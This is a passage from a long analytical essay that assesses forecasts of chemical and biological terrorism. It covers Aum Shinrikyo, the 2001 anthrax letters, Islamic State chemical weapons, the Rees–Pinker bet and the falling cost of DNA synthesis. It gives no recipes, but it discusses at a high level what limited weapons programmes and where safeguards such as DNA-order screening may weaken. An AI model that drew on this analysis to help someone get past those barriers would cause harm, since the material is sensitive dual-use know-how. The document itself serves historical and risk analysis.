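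Some of the bungling, however, came from problems that any secret weapons project would have. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprinted the study's main observations, including a trade-off between secrecy and skill. Aum's leaders did the important work themselves, which made it easier to hide but cut them off from people who knew more. A lone actor faces this trade-off in its most extreme form, with nobody to supply a missing skill or point out a mistake. But a lone actor would avoid another of Aum's problems, that senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

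Fear of the police also delayed the cult's weapons work, even though the police were very slow to act. In 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know existed. It did not resume work on biological weapons until 1992. An individual would have less to dismantle and might attract less attention, but would also have less money to start again.

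Danzig and colleagues advised treating another group's failures as a warning, because accidents and failed attacks did not discourage Aum Shinrikyo, and its significant failures came before or alongside its successes. This fits the chemical programme, whose botched attack in March 1994 came three months before the Matsumoto attack, but fits the biological programme less well, because after several years of attempts the cult had still produced nothing that harmed anyone.

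### What experts expected after Tokyo

Predictions of more attacks began before anyone knew who had carried out the first. In The Moscow Times' *Tokyo Attack*, the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman said that "we've definitely crossed a threshold" and called the attack a nightmare scenario come true. US officials feared that extremist groups, organised criminals or "oddballs seeking attention" would imitate it. Experts quoted in the article thought a science graduate could make sarin, although Michael Moodie, of an arms control institute in Washington, thought delivering it would be harder.

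An article in Times Higher Education argued that groups around the world might feel driven to carry out their own version of the Tokyo attack, because the public gets used to violence and terrorists have to commit more spectacular acts to attract the same attention. This is a claim about groups using chemical weapons, and the word "might" makes it almost impossible to refute.

The historian Walter Laqueur made the best-known prediction in *Postmodern Terrorism* (Laqueur, 1996). He wrote that most terrorist groups were unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future but that "some almost certainly will". He thought chemical weapons were the most likely choice and biological weapons the least likely, because biological weapons were so hard to store and disperse. He also predicted that future terrorists would be "individuals or like-minded people working in very small groups".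 He thought such people might have the skill to steal, buy or make what they needed, and would not share the restraints of governments.

Laqueur's examples of the new terrorist were the Unabomber, who mailed parcel bombs in the United States for almost two decades, and the men who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. All of them used explosives, so their attacks were good evidence that a few people could evade detection and kill, but not that a few people could make a nerve agent. His evidence about chemical weapons came from Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with thousands of members.

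Bale and Ackerman recount in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats* that many experts described the Tokyo attack as a "qualitative leap" that would inspire other terrorists. Terrorists had used poisons before, but Aum was the first terrorist organisation to use a chemical that armies had developed for war. Tucker thought in *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* that the attack had weakened a long-standing psychological taboo. His article opened a debate in *Politics and the Life Sciences*, where several respondents were less worried. Roberts questioned in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* whether the attack was a watershed. *Chemical and Biological Terrorism after Tokyo* argued that one chemical attack did not make nuclear or biological attacks more likely, and observed that the public outside Japan had reacted less strongly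 than experts had predicted. In *Weapons of Mass Impact*, Stern expected some terrorists to find such weapons attractive but doubted that they would use biological weapons to kill hundreds of thousands of people.

Other sceptics concentrated on motives. Four days after the attack, the Los Angeles Times' *Playing on Fears of a New World Disorder* (1995) called it an aberration. Terrorists could already have killed far more people with ordinary explosives, the commentary argued, and they had mostly chosen not to because they wanted to keep their supporters, hold their groups together and avoid provoking governments too far. It made exceptions for religious fanatics and observed that past schemes of mass murder usually came from deranged individuals, mad conspiracies or cults. It did not think that chemical weapons were especially hard to make. A good deal of the disagreement in 1995 was therefore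 about who would want such weapons, and less about who could produce them. (In a 1985 survey that the commentary cited, 69 percent of terrorism experts had thought a chemical attack causing or threatening mass casualties at least somewhat likely by 2000.)

Zanders, who worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm, accepted that terrorists could acquire the weapons but expected them to face "enormous obstacles" and thought that anything they made would probably be of much lower quality than what armies had. He also criticised analysts for estimating the danger in a way that couldn't distinguish what was possible from what was likely. They knew very little about the terrorists and a lot about their own countries' weaknesses, so they listed the weaknesses, imagined the worst that could happen and treated the result as a threat.

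In *The Great Superterrorism Scare*, the political scientist Ehud Sprinzak (1998) challenged the whole American preoccupation with superterrorism. According to *Superterrorism* (Young, 1998), a summary posted to a mailing list at the time, he asked who was promoting the fear, who benefited from it and whether it diverted resources from smaller but genuine threats. Specialists still debate whether the attention to Aum led the United States to underestimate conventional terrorism before 2001.

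### Chlorine and mustard in Iraq and Syria

The next sustained use of chemicals by a non-state organisation came more than a decade later, during the Iraq War, when al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a chlorine bombing campaign in 2006 and 2007. The blasts killed people, but the gas did not. American forces worked hard to secure chlorine supplies and killed or captured many of the people responsible. This is direct evidence that countermeasures stopped some attackers, and most cases in which a quiet period followed a warning lack such evidence. However, the gas was already failing to kill people, so the countermeasures cannot explain why it caused no deaths.

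Al-Qaeda in Iraq later became the Islamic State, which seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014. It used chlorine bombs dozens of times against the Iraqi army and Syrian Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, a blistering agent, and put it into bombs and rockets. The gas was weaker than what armies had used in the First World War.

The Islamic State was about as well equipped as any terrorist organisation that forecasters in 1995 could have imagined. It had some 30,000 fighters, attracted about 40,000 recruits from around the world, and held territory where it could work without hiding from local police. It had also openly abandoned the restraints that the sceptics had relied on. Yet it did not produce a chemical weapon that killed on a large scale, which strongly supports Zanders's view that making an effective weapon is difficult. But the Islamic State was also fighting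 several armies, and a group with the same resources in peacetime might have got further.

Both organisations used chemicals mostly to supplement bombs and rockets in a war they were already fighting. Neither copied the Tokyo attack in another peaceful city, which was what the forecasters of 1995 had mainly feared. They may have known about Aum, but an insurgent in Iraq could think of using chlorine without having heard of the group.

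### Plots by individuals

The individuals who have tried to make poisons for attacks have had even less success. Several chose ricin, a plant toxin on the border between chemical and biological weapons. In 2003 Kamel Bourgass, a militant in Britain with links to al-Qaeda, tried to produce it. In 2018 German authorities uncovered another attempt, by a Tunisian Islamic State supporter living in Cologne. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who was carrying material for making ricin and had links to the Islamic State's regional affiliate. None of the three used ricin in an attack.

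These cases support the weak claim that some individuals want to use poison in attacks. They provide less evidence about whether such people can get the means to do so, because the police intervened and it is uncertain what the men could eventually have done. All three also supported or had links to a larger movement, so they may not have been lone actors in the strict sense. The Gujarat case might have revealed more if it had gone on longer, because a doctor has more relevant training than most people.

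Counting such plots is difficult because many reports turn out to be false or insignificant. Leitenberg's *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* has a category for incidents that supposedly involved chemical or biological agents but either contained none or had no significant effect. A researcher who counts every report will find many amateur poisoners, but far fewer who had a working weapon. No individual is known to have caused mass casualties with a chemical weapon that they made.

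The words "that they made" are needed to exclude Bhopal. If the gas leak there was sabotage, one employee could have caused it by interfering with a plant that somebody else had built, without having to obtain, produce or disperse an agent as Aum did. Bhopal is therefore some evidence about the security of chemical plants but very little about whether an individual can make a weapon at home.

### How the forecasts turned out

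Laqueur correctly predicted that some groups would use chemical weapons, as al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State later did, but he gave no date, so his prediction could never have failed. He was also right to expect chemical weapons before nuclear ones. Both correct predictions concern organisations with money and many members. He also expected terrorists to work increasingly alone or in tiny groups. That may describe attacks with guns and vehicles well, but it has not come true for mass killing with chemicals.

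Laqueur wrote that "of 100 attempts at terrorist superviolence, 99 would fail" but that the single success could be worse than anything the world had seen. None of the 517 or more cases in the Maryland database was such a success. If each case had carried a 1 percent chance of one, the probability of seeing none would have been 0.99⁵¹⁷, or about 1 in 180. But many of those cases were feeble or never reached an attack. If only 50 were serious attempts at mass killing, the probability of seeing none would have been about 60 percent. Whether the record is consistent with Laqueur's figure therefore depends on which cases count as attempts.

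The prediction of a wave of imitators was largely wrong. Writing about a decade after Tokyo, Bale and Ackerman found no significant rise in actual incidents, though they were worried by recent plots that authorities had interrupted. They thought neither the believers in a qualitative leap nor the sceptics had been entirely right. *13 Years since Tokyo* (2008) noted that the predicted "superterrorism" had still not arrived. Leitenberg's review notes that after Tokyo and the anthrax letters of 2001, several senior figures predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, but none occurred in that time.

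Japan banned the production and possession of sarin, restricted groups connected with mass killings and set up specialised police units. These measures could have prevented a second Aum in Japan, but they can't explain the lack of imitators elsewhere. Other countries tightened their own controls to varying degrees, and it is hard to tell how many attackers this deterred. The Islamic State operated largely beyond the reach of such laws and still made poor chemical weapons, so the difficulty of making them must be a substantial part of the explanation.

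Sceptics who argued that terrorists had little motive to use chemical weapons were right about most groups, which continued to prefer guns and bombs. Their argument is weakest for individuals, who have no supporters to alienate and no organisation to hold together, a point Laqueur made as a reason for alarm. If restraint had been the main barrier to chemical attacks, lone actors should have been the first to carry them out. The successful attacks came instead from a wealthy cult and from insurgent armies, whose chemicals themselves had much less effect. Very few individuals may have been interested, since a gun is simpler, but those who did try to make poisons do not seem to have come close to matching Aum.

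The experts who said in 1995 that a science graduate could make sarin may still have been right about some graduates. Aum showed that people with scientific training could do it when they had money, buildings and several years. No individual is publicly known to have done it without those resources. The evidence better supports Tucker's claim in *Toxic Terror* that chemical and biological weapons were within the technical reach of "sophisticated terrorist organizations". Even this claim was too strong for biological weapons, because Aum had the organisation and the money but never produced a working one.

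## The 2001 anthrax letters and the forecast of biological attack

American officials in the late 1990s expected that somebody would succeed with biological weapons where Aum Shinrikyo had failed. In October 2000 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that President Bill Clinton had put the chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years at "100 percent", a remark that Mueller includes in his compilation. The forecast came true eleven months later, when somebody began posting anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died.

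### What Clinton forecast

Clinton's own words, in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), were more cautious. He told the two New York Times reporters that Americans probably shouldn't worry too much about the very near term. But he thought it "highly likely to happen sometime in the next few years" that a group, probably of terrorists, would try or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon. He gave no percentage, and a threat alone was enough to fulfil the forecast. Clinton mentioned that California had just had more than a dozen false anthrax alarms in about a month. If a group had deliberately caused even one of them, his forecast was already true. Clarke may have been repeating a private remark, so we can't tell who turned "highly likely" into a certainty.

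The attacks Clinton described were larger than the 2001 anthrax attack. He imagined terrorists hiring a "genius scientist", and an attack on a rally of 10,000 people in Washington. He also said that if nothing had happened in 20 years and his critics called him "a kook", he would be the happiest man on Earth, because the quiet would be due in no small measure to his government's efforts. By that reasoning, he would have been right whether or not an attack came.

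According to Wright's *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), it had become conventional wisdom by the end of Clinton's presidency that terrorists with biological weapons posed a huge threat to the United States, although informed people inside and outside his administration disagreed.

### The letters and their effects

The attacker posted the letters in two batches. Letters postmarked 18 September 2001 went to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*, and those postmarked 9 October went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another envelope probably reached American Media, a publisher in Florida, but nobody found it. The notes in the recovered envelopes included the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great".

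The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least 22 people who caught anthrax. Half of them had inhaled the spores, and five of these died. The letters were not addressed to any of the five, who were a photo editor at American Media, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

The letters caused far more disruption than the death toll suggests. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, and the Postal Service closed one sorting centre in Washington for more than two years and another in New Jersey for more than three. Cleaning the Capitol Hill buildings alone cost $27 million.

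With the wording Clarke reported, the forecast has a Brier score of 0, the best possible. If it had specified an attack with 100 deaths, it would have scored 1, the worst. The claims about access and use came true, but the mass-casualty claim, which most people had in mind when they worried about biological weapons, did not.

### The case against Ivins

Investigators considered more than 1,000 possible suspects. They first spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He had commissioned a study of an anthrax attack by mail, and around the time of the mailings he was taking an antibiotic that treats the disease. He was innocent, and the government eventually paid him $5.8 million.

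In 2007, the FBI concluded from genetic tests that the anthrax in the letters descended from a flask of spores that Bruce Ivins had created and maintained at the same institute. Investigators then worked to rule out everyone else with access to the flask. They also found that Ivins had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night before each mailing, and that he had a habit of mailing packages from distant towns under false names. The letters came from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, close to an office of a student sorority he had been obsessed with for decades. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial. The Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

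The FBI had asked the National Academies to review its science. In the resulting report, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), a National Research Council committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which laboratories around the world use for research, and that it had not been genetically engineered. But the committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the origin of the spores. The letters and the flask shared several mutations, which was consistent with the FBI's account but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's stock, and the FBI had not rigorously explored this possibility.

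According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to test whether the mutations were unique to Ivins's flask, but nobody carried them out. *Anthrax* (2014), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, judged the genetic tests generally valid but criticised the FBI for giving no measure of uncertainty. Without one, a reader can't tell how often an unrelated sample would have matched by chance. Neither the GAO nor the National Academies committee took a position on Ivins's guilt. The committee had no mandate to review the detective work, and the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) adds that the committee saw no classified material.

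Reporters found problems in the rest of the case. Prosecutors had said that Ivins tried to hide his guilt by giving investigators a misleading sample in April 2002. ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, a joint investigation with two other news organisations, reported that he had made available at least three other samples containing the telltale mutations, one of them after April. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work for the FBI had helped link Ivins to the spores, said she would have voted to acquit him. Rachel Lieber, the lead prosecutor, replied that critics were attacking individual pieces of a large body of evidence. The FBI also disputed the reporting in a letter to *The New York Times*. According to ProPublica's *The FBI Responds to Our Anthrax Stories*, the letter largely repeated the bureau's earlier claims.

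Ivins remains the most plausible publicly named suspect. The evidence against him includes access to the flask, which Hatfill never had. But investigators never proved that Ivins made the powder or travelled to Princeton, and they had already wrongly suspected Hatfill on circumstantial evidence.

### One person or one specialist

If the FBI is right, the case supports both sides of the argument about lone actors. One person planned and carried out a fatal biological attack without an accomplice, and investigators took about six years to settle on him. But he had spent some 20 years working on anthrax in a government laboratory, which gave him the bacteria, the equipment and an excuse to be there at night, so he did not face the barriers that stopped Aum.

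The doubts about Ivins weaken the alarming reading more than the reassuring one. Scientists isolated the Ames strain from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it, so whether or not Ivins was guilty, the attacker almost certainly got the bacteria, directly or indirectly, from a research stock. But the claim that one person did everything depends on the FBI having found the right man. If it did not, there may have been more than one attacker.

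Nobody knows how much of Ivins's expertise the attack required. The National Research Council's committee found no scientific basis for estimating the attacker's skill or for saying whether the work took a few days or several months. In his defence, former colleagues told ProPublica that Ivins had never worked with dried anthrax and could not have made the powder in his laboratory without contaminating it. If he was guilty, he must have taught himself part of the work in secret. That would also be worrying, although he already had two decades of experience.

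The small number of deaths is also weak evidence about what such a person could do, because the attacker may not have wanted to kill many people. The first letters advised the recipients to take penicillin. Prosecutors believed that Ivins feared for his work on anthrax vaccines and wanted to show that the country needed it, for which a scare would have been enough. (His former boss disputes the motive and says the Pentagon had already approved a full year's money for a new vaccine.)

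Most forecasts about individuals were based on equipment getting cheaper and instructions becoming more widely available, but the anthrax letters depended on neither trend. Fort Detrick had held the Ames strain for two decades, and a disturbed employee could have misused it in almost any of those years. The danger from insiders depends more on how many there are and how well their employers know them than on either trend. After the attacks, Congress approved billions of dollars for biodefence. If that money put more people in contact with dangerous pathogens, it may have increased the number of insiders who could carry out another such attack.

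### Whether anyone could have stopped an insider

A panel of nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, reviewed Ivins's medical records after his death and concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). Ivins had a long psychiatric history before the Army hired him in 1980. According to CBS News' *Panel*, he left this history off his annual medical forms but signed several waivers that would have let the Army read his records. He also gave investigators the name of a psychiatrist to whom he had revealed a dangerous side, but they never interviewed her. Colleagues who watched him deteriorate in his last months at work did not report it.

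The panel also thought that his psychiatric history added to the evidence of his guilt, but its independence on this point is open to question because its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had advised the FBI on the same investigation. A commentary in The Hospitalist noted that professional guidelines warn psychologists against such double roles because of the risk of bias. The panel also reviewed his file knowing that the letters had killed five people. Many people with troubled psychiatric histories never harm anyone, and a file that looks like an obvious warning in hindsight may have looked ordinary in 1980.

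In *Lessons not learned*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Culp (2013) argued that American microbiology had largely ignored the problem of insider threats. Two expert panels had considered whether scientists who work with dangerous pathogens should accept the kind of monitoring that nuclear workers do, such as random drug tests and yearly psychological assessments. Both rejected it for most laboratories and recommended a "culture of responsibility" in which colleagues look out for one another. New federal rules in 2012 required laboratories to plan for insider threats but did not require additional screening.

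The panels worried about wrongly accusing innocent scientists and driving talented people out of the field. Suppose one laboratory worker in 10,000 is dangerous, and a test catches nine out of ten dangerous workers but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Employers who tested 10,000 workers would have to investigate about 500 innocent people to have a good chance of finding the dangerous one. Culp thought false suspicion might be acceptable when the potential harm was so great, and he found hardly any evidence that strict monitoring had driven scientists away from nuclear work. He also noted that the panels offered little evidence that their preferred approach worked.

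### Al-Qaeda's biological programme

In the autumn of 2001, nearly everyone in American intelligence expected al-Qaeda to attack again soon, and for some weeks the anthrax letters looked like the start of that attack. The fear persisted after investigators turned their attention to American laboratories. Mueller's compilation quotes CIA director George Tenet as telling the Senate in February 2003, "Bin Laden has a sophisticated biological weapons capability." This was a claim that bin Laden already had access to the technology. Clinton had been more careful in 1999, when he said only that bin Laden's network had tried to get chemical weapons and might have tried to get biological ones.

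Tenet's claim had a real programme behind it. In early 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, recruited a Pakistani government biologist, Rauf Ahmed, to set up a laboratory in Kandahar, Afghanistan. He separately enlisted Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a degree in biochemistry, to work on anthrax. Neither man knew about the other's work. By some accounts, Sufaat told al-Zawahiri in August 2001 that he had produced a lethal strain.

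But al-Qaeda lost its laboratory in the American invasion of Afghanistan that autumn, and police arrested both men in December, more than a year before Tenet spoke. The National Research Council's committee later learned that investigators had tested samples from an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. The tests found traces of Ames DNA, but not consistently, and nobody could grow anthrax from the samples. The committee asked for a fuller review, because a confirmed match could have reopened the question of who sent the letters.

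The public evidence suggests that al-Qaeda had an ambitious project with trained staff, but not a sophisticated capability. It is not enough to determine whether the project would have succeeded if al-Qaeda had kept its sanctuary. Soldiers and police interrupted the project after less than three years, whereas Aum had several years and failed largely without outside interference. Al-Zawahiri understood the problem of tacit knowledge, since he looked for trained scientists instead of relying on manuals. But al-Qaeda was a large organisation protected by the Taliban government, and an individual would have had neither its money nor a safe place to work.

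Other forecasts from 2003 had deadlines. In April John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the United Nations, wrote of a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a nuclear or other weapon of mass destruction within two years. No such attack had taken place by April 2005, and the chlorine bombs in Iraq began more than a year after that. Negroponte predicted only an "attempt", however, so a generous judge could count a foiled plot. In November 2003 the commentator David Rothkopf reported on a meeting of more than 200 senior business and government executives. Almost three-quarters thought a major terrorist strike on the United States likely before the end of 2004, and a similar number expected it to be worse than 11 September and thought it might well involve weapons of mass destruction. Rothkopf called them "serious people, not prone to hysteria or panic", but no major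 strike on the United States took place in that period.

### Attacks by outsiders

A commune carried out the biological attack that made the most people ill in the United States. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food with salmonella in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, hoping to keep other voters at home during a county election. At least 751 people fell ill, over 30 times as many as in 2001, but none died. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the attack came to light only about a year later, when the commune's leaders fell out with one another.

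Only a few members took part, but the commune had thousands of followers, its own town and its own medical staff, so we can learn little from the case about what one person could do. It does show how much success depends on the choice of agent. The Rajneeshees succeeded with an ordinary germ that rarely kills healthy adults, while Aum, which was far richer, tried to use deadly germs and harmed nobody with them.

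The Oregon attack also makes Clinton's forecast look less bold. The forecast set no minimum number of victims, so even a small attack would have fulfilled it. By 1999 the United States had seen at least one biological attack in the previous 15 years. At a rate of one every 15 years, the chance of another within ten years would be 1 − (14/15)¹⁰, or just under 50 percent, before considering chemical weapons or any new danger. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single event.

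The would-be ricin attackers in Britain, Germany and India achieved much less, and none of them used the poison. Kamel Bourgass, the man in the British case, killed a police officer with a kitchen knife while resisting arrest. A Soviet-bloc intelligence service almost certainly carried out the best-known ricin murder, that of the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov in London in 1978.

Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even a successful plot could not have caused the kind of epidemic Clinton worried about. An outsider who wanted what the anthrax attacker had would probably still have needed access to somebody else's laboratory. Forecasters of synthetic biology expect that need to disappear.

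## Cheap biology and the bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

Around the time of the anthrax letters, a few scientists began to forecast that biology would move from large institutions into people's homes, as computing had. Among the first was Rob Carlson, an American physicist who had moved into biology. He wrote in *Open source Biology And Its Impact On Industry* (2001) that biological engineering would go "from profession, to vocation, to avocation", because cheap equipment for reading and making DNA would let anyone who wanted to learn the details take part.

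In *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies* (2003), Carlson plotted how much DNA one person could read (*sequencing*) or make from chemicals (*synthesis*) in a day with the machines then on sale. He found that biology was keeping up with Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Automated instruments were taking over work that had once needed a doctorate, older machines were being sold on eBay, and Carlson thought the home molecular biology laboratory was not far off. He opposed government restrictions on the tools, arguing that a ban would create a black market that the police could hardly watch, while an open community of researchers could notice trouble and respond to it.

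Other writers used the same trend to warn about weapons. Christopher Chyba, a scientist who works on arms control, and Alex Greninger argued in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism* (2004) that international rules had kept the number of nuclear states to eight or nine. The spread of biotechnology, they wrote, "seems unstoppable", because medicine and farming gain so much from it. *Biotechnology and biosecurity*, a later chapter by Chyba and Ali Nouri, cited Carlson's figures and the example of the personal computer, and forecast that DNA synthesis would become increasingly available to small groups and even individuals. In *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, Chyba limited the warning to people "with the necessary technical competence". Much of the later argument has been about how many people have that competence.

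Carlson was uneasy about how others interpreted the curves. In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (2005), he wrote that they were not a quantitative prediction and that he was not proposing a Moore's Law for biology. But he guessed that they gave a lower bound on how fast laboratory productivity would rise.

### The terms of the bet

In 2003 Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a book titled *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100, and the misuse of biology was one of his main reasons. He also entered a prediction on Long Bets, a website where people bet money for charity on claims about the future. In his supporting argument, which the science writer Matt Ridley quoted in *The Spectator* in December 2024, Rees wrote that by 2020 there would be "thousands – even millions"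 of people able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. He worried about organised terrorists but also about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who design computer viruses, and he thought governments would enforce biological regulations about as well as they enforce drug laws.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist who had written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, took up the bet in 2017. The Long Now Foundation (2020), which runs the site, gives the main terms, and Ostertag, in *All We Have Is Each Other*, reproduces Rees's definitions:

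- **Event:** bioterror or "bioerror", which Rees defined as something with the same effect as a terror attack that happens by inadvertence.
- **Threshold:** one million casualties from a single event within a six-month period.
- **Date:** the period had to start by 31 December 2020.
- **Counting:** the highest figure from the World Health Organization (WHO) or the American or British public health authorities, ideally including people who needed hospital treatment and leaving out indirect deaths.
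- **Stake:** $400, which would go to a charity of the winner's choice.

These are better resolution criteria than most forecasts in this field have had, but they don't specify an actor. Rees could have won the bet through the actions of a terrorist army, a government scientist or a teenager with a kit.

Pinker first argued on the site that people overrate the chance of any disaster they can picture, and that they treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. He then cited the base rate, counting only two successful bioterror attacks, the Oregon salmonella poisonings and the anthrax letters. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. He also expected complicated plots to go wrong.

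Rees and Pinker set out their disagreement together in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an essay for the *New Statesman*. Rees argued that one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, so rare extreme events make up most of the risk. Building a nuclear weapon requires conspicuous special-purpose equipment, whereas biologists use small machines that also have peaceful purposes. Rees thought that if the damage from one success could spread around the world, it was little comfort that most plots would fail.

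Pinker's base rate is weak evidence against a forecast that conditions are changing, because Rees never said that an attack on this scale had been likely in the past. Pinker's point about the small number of capable and willing people is stronger, and it is evidence against Rees's own figures. If one in every million capable people carries out a catastrophic attack each year, then with a million capable people, the chance of five years without an attack is less than 1 percent. With 5,000 capable people, it is about 98 percent. The absence of such an attack is evidence against "millions", unless willing people are much rarer than that, but is compatible with "thousands". Rees could perhaps have reached the lower figure by counting only professional microbiologists.

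### How COVID-19 complicated the result

The COVID-19 pandemic easily passed the bet's threshold. Ridley put the toll at at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. The result therefore depended on whether the virus had spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began.

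When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed that they could not dismiss a leak of an altered virus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they postponed the decision. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that the pandemic more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) explained that their original terms had been too vague to settle and that they had borrowed this criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters gave such statements a 2 percent chance in Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*.

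Ridley, who favours the leak hypothesis, checked the listed agencies a few weeks before the deadline and found that none had adopted it. One of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. No two agencies are on record as having changed their position by the end of the year, so Pinker won under the agreed rule. Yet by then both Rees and Pinker leaned towards a laboratory origin, the explanation that would have made Rees the winner. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted" that way, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. Pinker accepted that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question.

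Rees might have won with different judges and a later deadline. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the pandemic's origin, but in June 2025 a WHO-appointed expert panel judged, after more than three years of work, that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO (2025) nevertheless kept every hypothesis open, because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions in its laboratories. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the panel's 27 original members repeated in 2026 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

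The journalist Rachel Carlson reported in *Animal spillover?* (2026) that the argument revived in July 2026 with the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former head of American infectious disease research. A month later, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* (2026) reported that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, still favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as two years earlier. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had just won $250,000 by betting that they would not change sides. He said he had relied on the merits of the case, but at least as much on the thought that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event.

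Even proof of a leak would not confirm the forecast about malicious amateurs. The Wuhan Institute is a state laboratory with professional virologists, and a leak from it would have been an accident, which fits Rees's definition of bioerror. It would not show that an untrained person could obtain or make a dangerous virus, or that anybody wanted to release one. Laboratories had such accidents long before biology became cheap. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant and killed at least 66 people. In 2007, the Pirbright laboratory in England caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock.

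The bet therefore combined two dangers with different causes. The danger of an accident depends mainly on how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and how carefully they do it, while the danger of an attack depends on how many people are able and willing to carry one out. In the *New Statesman* essay, Rees and Pinker describe the worst case as "a deranged loner with biotech expertise". Such a person would resemble Bruce Ivins more than a hobbyist in a garage. Pinker's win is also poor evidence of what hobbyists could do, since thousands of them could have gained the ability to carry out an attack by 2020 without anyone using it.

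### What became cheaper

Reading DNA has become much cheaper. The international project that published the first draft of the human genome in 2001 had a $3 billion budget. The price of sequencing a genome later fell from $10,000 to around $600 in about a decade, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. But sequencing only reads the DNA an organism already has, so its price matters less to the forecast than the price of synthesizing DNA.

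According to the Stanford review, the price of gene synthesis also fell, from $4 a base (one "letter" of DNA) in 2003 to $0.04 in 2023. That is a drop of about 21 percent a year. In his 2010 book *Biology Is Technology*, quoted on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, Carlson forecast that the few thousand dollars then needed for one gene would pay for much larger constructs in five to ten years. He was right about the price, as a gene of 1,000 bases cost about $40 at the 2023 price.

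The fall was uneven, though. Carlson kept updating the curves on his website, and the posts collected in synthesis.cc's *On DNA and Transistors* record that sequencing machines improved much faster than Moore's Law. The curve for synthesis machines stopped in about 2008 because, as of 2013, nobody had publicly released a newer machine. By about 2016 he estimated that gene prices were falling only about 5 percent a year. His 2005 guess was right about sequencing but wrong about synthesis.

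Carlson's explanation undermines the comparison with personal computers. Chip makers could sell more transistors every year because customers wanted more of them in every device. A company that brews a drug in yeast needs only one correct copy of the DNA, which the yeast duplicates as it grows. Demand for synthetic genes was therefore small, and several companies were competing for it. One market survey that Carlson cites estimated the worldwide market at about $137 million in 2014. New firms planned to make the DNA in central factories and mail it to customers instead of selling machines.

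Cheap DNA thus reached amateurs mostly as a service. This weakened one barrier, since customers do not need to own a synthesis machine or know how to run one. But companies can check orders and the people placing them, and many do, which would be impossible if the machines were in thousands of garages. Manufacturers have since begun selling benchtop synthesis machines again, so this safeguard may not last.

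Much of the work was also no easier after prices fell. In 2013 Carlson wrote that nobody could design a synthetic genetic circuit with more than a handful of working components, so customers could already buy far more DNA than they knew how to use. He estimated that research made up only 1 to 10 percent of the cost of a typical product, and DNA was a small part of that. Companies spent most of their money on turning a laboratory result into something that worked for customers. An attacker could skip making the product marketable but would still have to make it work outside the laboratory.

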